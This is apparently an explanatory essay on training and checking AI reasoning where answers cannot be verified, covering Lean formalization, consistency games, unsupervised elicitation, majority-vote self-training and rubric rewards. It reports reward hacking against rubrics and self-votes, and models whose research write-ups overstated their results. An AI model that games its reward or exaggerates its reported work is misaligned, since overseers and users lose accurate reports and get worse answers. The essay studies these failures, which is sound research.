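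This was quick because experts had already checked the definitions. Mathlib has over 100,000 of them, and more than 700 people have contributed to the library, according to Hales. If a theorem needs definitions that mathlib lacks, somebody has to add them before stating it. In November 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib. A mistake in any definition in that code could change the meaning of the formal statement.

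Lean can also check every step of a proof that assumes an important result without proving it. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence formalized a paper presenting a counterexample, found by ChatGPT, to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The company's Lean proof showed that the counterexample followed from a deep theorem in number theory, but it didn't prove that theorem, which takes more than 100 pages. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used OpenAI's Sol model to produce a proof that assumed only the axioms of mathematics.

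Some of the October papers have a similar gap. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, claims to settle it completely, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement and adds that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main result. Still, a reader who knew only that the paper "has a Lean proof" could easily think the conjecture was settled.

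Nobody can prove an accidentally false statement, such as the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zeros. But a true statement weaker than the intended one can still be proved, so finding a proof doesn't show that the statement is the intended one.

Readers of AI-generated Lean code must also check that it compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until it compiled on a machine the company lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker can also have faults, and Lean has had a soundness bug. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, notes that the part people have to trust is small, and that they can export a proof and check it with independent software.

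Comparing a statement with its intended meaning is harder to automate. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean for the Erdős counterexample in three weeks, while mathlib's 2.3 million lines took nine years. If AI systems also write the definitions, people will have far more of them to check. Avigad and colleagues support a large effort to formalize mathematics, but they are deeply worried by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

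Developers could train a verifier on expert-graded examples, as DeepSeek did for proofs, to check whether formal statements match their prose versions. But Lean couldn't check the verifier's answers, because the intended meaning exists only in the prose and in mathematicians' minds.

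## What can guide reasoning where no answer can be checked?

Consistency checks can expose errors in a chess engine's scores even when nobody knows the correct scores. Paul Christiano proposed using such checks to train AI systems on questions whose answers nobody can verify.

### A game of contradictions

In Arbital's *Learning and logic*, Christiano starts with logical statements that are easy to write down but far too costly to evaluate. Developers could train a model on easy statements, whose truth they can work out, and hope that it does as well on hard ones. He was skeptical, because nobody could tell whether it did. He suggested a game between two models instead. An estimator assigns probabilities to statements, and a challenger earns a reward for finding contradictions among them. There are four kinds of challenge:

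1. For any statements A and B, P(A) must equal P(A and B) + P(A and not B).
2. A general statement must be exactly as likely as the same statement combined with one of its instances. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" already covers 100, so adding "and so is 100" should change nothing.
3. Obviously equivalent statements, such as "A and B" and "B and A", must have the same probability.
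4. A statement that someone has observed to be true must have a probability of 1.

Suppose the estimator assigns P(A) = 0.7, P(A and B) = 0.5 and P(A and not B) = 0.4. Since B is either true or false, the last two should add up to 0.7, but they add up to 0.9. The challenger wins the round without anyone needing to know whether A is true. Christiano's suggested penalty grows with the distance to the nearest consistent set of numbers, which here is about 0.757, 0.425 and 0.332. The game resembles the market in logical induction, with one trained challenger in place of all the traders.

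Four simple rules can expose failures of mathematical induction, even though none of them mentions it. Suppose the estimator assigns a high probability to the claim that 0 has some property, and to the claim that whenever a number has it, the next number does too. But it assigns a low probability to 1,000,000 having it. The challenger can query 500,000, then keep halving the range in which the answer changes. After about 20 queries, it will have found two neighboring numbers that the estimator treats differently, and the rules do cover that contradiction.

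Christiano thought the scheme's most important deficiency was that the challenger's questions might not be relevant. Some contradictions will always remain, so the training never finishes, and it makes the estimator consistent only on the kinds of questions the challenger tends to generate. The challenger could keep earning rewards on trivial puzzles forever, while the estimator never gives a sensible estimate for the one statement the developer cares about. He considered giving the challenger larger rewards for questions that the estimator treats as correlated with that statement, but saw no principled reason to expect this to work.

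He also worried that the judge was too simple, because it accepts only the four kinds of contradiction. Mathematicians often have good reasons that fall short of proof, such as a pattern that has held in every case so far, and an estimator can ignore such reasons without penalty. Developers could use human judgments to train a cleverer judge, but then a powerful challenger would have an incentive to manipulate the people making those judgments.

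Beliefs can also be consistent but false. A traveler who thinks the train leaves at 9:10 and the walk takes ten minutes will see no problem with setting out at 8:55, and will miss a train that leaves at 9:00. The traveler can't work out the right departure time by logic alone. Consistent but false beliefs are less of a problem in arithmetic, where the challenger can take the estimator through a calculation step by step until only the right result is consistent.

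### Labels without people

Researchers have since tried a version of this idea on real language models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models to judge claims without using any human judgments of those claims. "Elicitation" here means getting a model to use what it already learned from text. Their method looks for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", that maximizes

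U = α × (sum of log P(label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions).

P is the model's own probability and α is a weight. The first part is high when the model can predict any one label from the rest because the labels seem to follow a single idea. Without the second part, the model could sometimes score well by giving every claim the same label.

One of the paper's examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Labels that favor honesty and correct code support each other, so they score well. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and mostly keeps the changes that raise U.

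The table shows accuracy after training on different labels. The reference labels are the known right answers, except in the third row, where each came from one crowd worker.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
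| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time. The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake, and one of them reproduced them independently with different code. They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with rewards from a model that had learned only from such labels. On average it scored as well as a version that used Anthropic's own human labels, though it did worse on math and code.

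This is evidence that a model isn't limited to the level of the individual labeler, but it is weaker than it seems because the test answers in the third row are majority votes of four people. The model may have predicted what most people prefer better than any one crowd worker's label does, much as a vote among chess players avoids their individual blunders.

The method can only find ideas that the model already has. Wen's team invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to label the better poem in each pair. The model did no better than guessing, since its idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, proving that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the truth well. That's a reasonable assumption for school mathematics, but people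 most want help with questions where they can't tell whether it holds.

The labels can also track the wrong property. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods on math problems that came with one right and one wrong solution. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to identify which of politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about sums.

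Canavan and colleagues tested only related methods that take less compute, not Wen's method itself, and the models were fairly small. Their most worrying point, which doesn't depend on their results, is that a developer would use such a method where nobody has the right answers, and so couldn't tell if the labels reflected politics instead of truth.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A simpler way to train without an answer key is to have the model answer the same question many times and reward every attempt that agrees with the most common answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using 32 attempts per problem. On two of three sets of training problems, the model improved about as much as it did when rewarded for matching the true answers. On all three, its peak accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy.

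On the third and hardest set, the model's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward it gave itself rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This strategy earns the most reward possible under the rule, because identical answers always agree. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers.

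It is odd that the method works at all, because a vote on one problem can't add information about that problem. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by noting that each training step combines adjustments from hundreds of problems. If the wrong votes have nothing in common, the adjustments they cause mostly cancel out, while those from right votes add up.

They tested this by corrupting true labels and measuring how well the resulting direction of training agreed with the correct one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With 20% of the labels wrong at random, agreement stayed at 1. When they instead chose the 20% by a single rule based on solution length, agreement fell to 0.29. With 31% chosen this way, it was −0.13, so training pointed slightly the wrong way.

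The cancellation has benefits. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance would explain. Training on true answers still helped more than training on votes. On a standard set of 500 math problems, the majority answer was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on true answers.

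Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where people share a misconception, which agrees with Krestnikov's results with small models that learned from a consistent false rule. Shared tendencies may also explain the later collapse. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), removing a direction shared by many problems prevented collapse entirely, and training on more problems made it worse.

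The starting model also matters a great deal. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that of the standard models they tried, only those with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting, where the reward comes from the model's own answers. A Llama model began to benefit from such self-generated rewards only after examples of explicit, verified reasoning had supplied a standard. Learning from the final solutions alone was not enough.

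### Writing the standard down as a checklist

Developers can also describe what they want in a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for mentioning common causes. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets. An answer that meets only the first and last earns 7 points out of 10, for a reward of 0.7.

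Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show two ways that training a model against a rubric can go wrong. One is that the model applying the rubric may be too generous. They trained a small Qwen model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had three stronger models check the criteria for which it had just started to get credit. The three unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

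The rubric may also be incomplete, which a better grader can't fix. The three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they simply judged which answer was better. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the points in these rubrics were for including something. Rubric writers can fairly easily list what a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way it could mislead. The judges were language models, though they agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

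Changing the rubric during training seems to help. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the same model to compare pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps they added a new criterion and gave it half the weight, so that the model had less time to exploit any one criterion. The model kept improving past 1,000 steps, whereas with a fixed rubric progress stopped within a few hundred. Human readers preferred the stories from the model trained with the changing rubric to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

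This works because a model can often recognize the better of two stories even when it can't reliably write one that good. It is less clear how far this approach can improve a model's writing. A judge doesn't need to be very discerning to help a small model improve on its first attempts, and the frozen judge can't learn to recognize new strengths in a story.

Rubrics are also useful where answers can be checked. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that deduct credit for spurious steps in mathematics, which checking only the final answer would miss. It also reports a case where a mix of checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than either alone.

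### Philosophy without an answer key

Philosophers disagree even about the criteria for judging an answer. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman proposed adjusting rules of reasoning and conclusions to fit each other. People revise a rule if it leads to a conclusion they refuse to accept, and they reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule they refuse to give up. For example, someone who follows the rule "trust the larger study" might find a large study that used a broken thermometer, then change the rule to allow for bad measurements. Goodman thought that rules and judgments are justified when they fit together and no further changes are needed. John Rawls later called this state reflective equilibrium.

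Wen's method carries out half of this process. It revises judgments until they fit together, but the model that determines what fits stays the same throughout the search. Goodman's reasoners can also revise how they determine what fits.

Bad rules can also reach equilibrium. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that many people believe a long run of red at roulette makes black more likely. These people accept this as a general rule, apply it in particular cases, and see no conflict. Stich and Nisbett also found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that endorsed it. Probability theory exposed the mistake, and people could also check the rule by counting the results of many spins. Disputes about ethics or decision theory can't be settled by a similar test.

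In the comments under *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu was optimistic about this and described philosophy as much like science, with intuitions as the data and definitions, such as the logical induction criterion, as the hypotheses. Wei Dai objected that people have different intuitions, and that having good ones seems to be a large part of being good at philosophy. He added that being rational in other ways doesn't obviously give someone good intuitions. He thought MIRI couldn't build an AI that was competent at philosophy even if it solved every open problem on its agenda.

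Dai worries more broadly that people can't specify good philosophy well enough to train a model to do it. Rewarding arguments that people approve of would favor persuasive ones, and in philosophy nobody can later check which of them were right.

Philosophy may be harder for models to learn than the many other skills they picked up without a definition, because some of its answers can't be marked. The best models already do very well on decision theory questions on which experts agree, where their answers can be marked. On disputed questions, training can shift a model's answers, as it did Kimi's, but no answer key can show whether the shift is an improvement.

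Competence at philosophy might also conflict with other things developers want. A good philosopher is willing to doubt their own values, while developers usually want an AI to keep the values they gave it. One reply to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests using separate systems for philosophy research and for following instructions or acting for people, though its author wasn't sure whether this would avoid the conflict.

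In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks "we have a real shot" at handing safety research to AI systems, though with many ways to fail. Conceptual research is harder to hand over than experiments, because people can judge it only by thinking it through, whereas they can test experimental results much as they do in other sciences. He hopes automated experiments will help with conceptual research too, for example by showing how well different ways of supervising a model's arguments work in subjects where people can check the conclusions. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that supervision that works in those subjects will also work in philosophy, which nobody can test directly.

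In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. But he denies that developers must build an AI they could trust to rule the universe, whose motives would have to be "exactly right" after any amount of reflection. If he is right, an AI's philosophy could contain errors, as human philosophy surely does, without causing disaster, provided people remain able to correct it.

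### Research that nobody has done yet

Open-ended research is partly checkable. People can measure whether a new method works, but they need judgment to choose what to try and to decide what the results mean.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

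In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions on which human work was still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had worked on the questions judged the agents' results and rejected both.

One training method and two research questions are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The low scores in Epoch's test also can't be due to a lack of checks, because the models could measure how well each attempt worked. The overstated write-ups are more relevant to reasoning that can't be checked. Epoch could spot the exaggeration because it had the measurements, but readers of a philosophical essay that overstates its case by as much have nothing similar to compare it with.

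### Could AI write the missing criteria?

Models now write millions of lines of Lean to formalize mathematics, including its definitions. This doesn't show that they could write the definitions of good reasoning that people have failed to find. Someone who formalizes a known definition can compare the Lean version with a textbook, but there is no textbook version of good abstraction, or of "what would have happened if", to compare with.

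The closest thing to an AI-written standard in 2026 is the automatic rubric. Mahmoud's experiments used rubrics from RubricHub, a 2026 project that generates them in large numbers from reference answers. These rubrics gave about 90% of their points for including things and led to longer, less accurate answers. Rubrics written by people have the same fault to a lesser degree. In HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the share was 76%. Each rubric also covers only one question, so even a perfect collection of them would not be a general account of good reasoning.

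Ruthenis proposes a more general definition in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, building on Wentworth's work on natural latents. He defines philosophical reasoning as finding concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. By this standard, phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought was released by burning, was a bad concept because it needed a different explanation for each material. To explain why metals get heavier when they burn, chemists had to give it negative weight. But Ruthenis leaves open how to choose what to group together, and his definition covers the discovery of concepts better than it covers arguments about what is right.

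AI could help a great deal with testing such proposals. Garrabrant's team proved that desirable properties follow from their definition of logical induction. Such proofs are ordinary mathematics, and Lean can check them. A model could write them for hundreds of candidate definitions and look for awkward cases that people missed.

No AI system has yet produced a definition of good reasoning that researchers generally accept. If one did, they would still have to judge whether it captured what they meant by good reasoning, as Gödel judged Turing's definition of computation. A definition will eventually conflict with a judgment that seemed obvious, and someone will have to decide which to give up. Goodman described that choice but gave no rule for making it.
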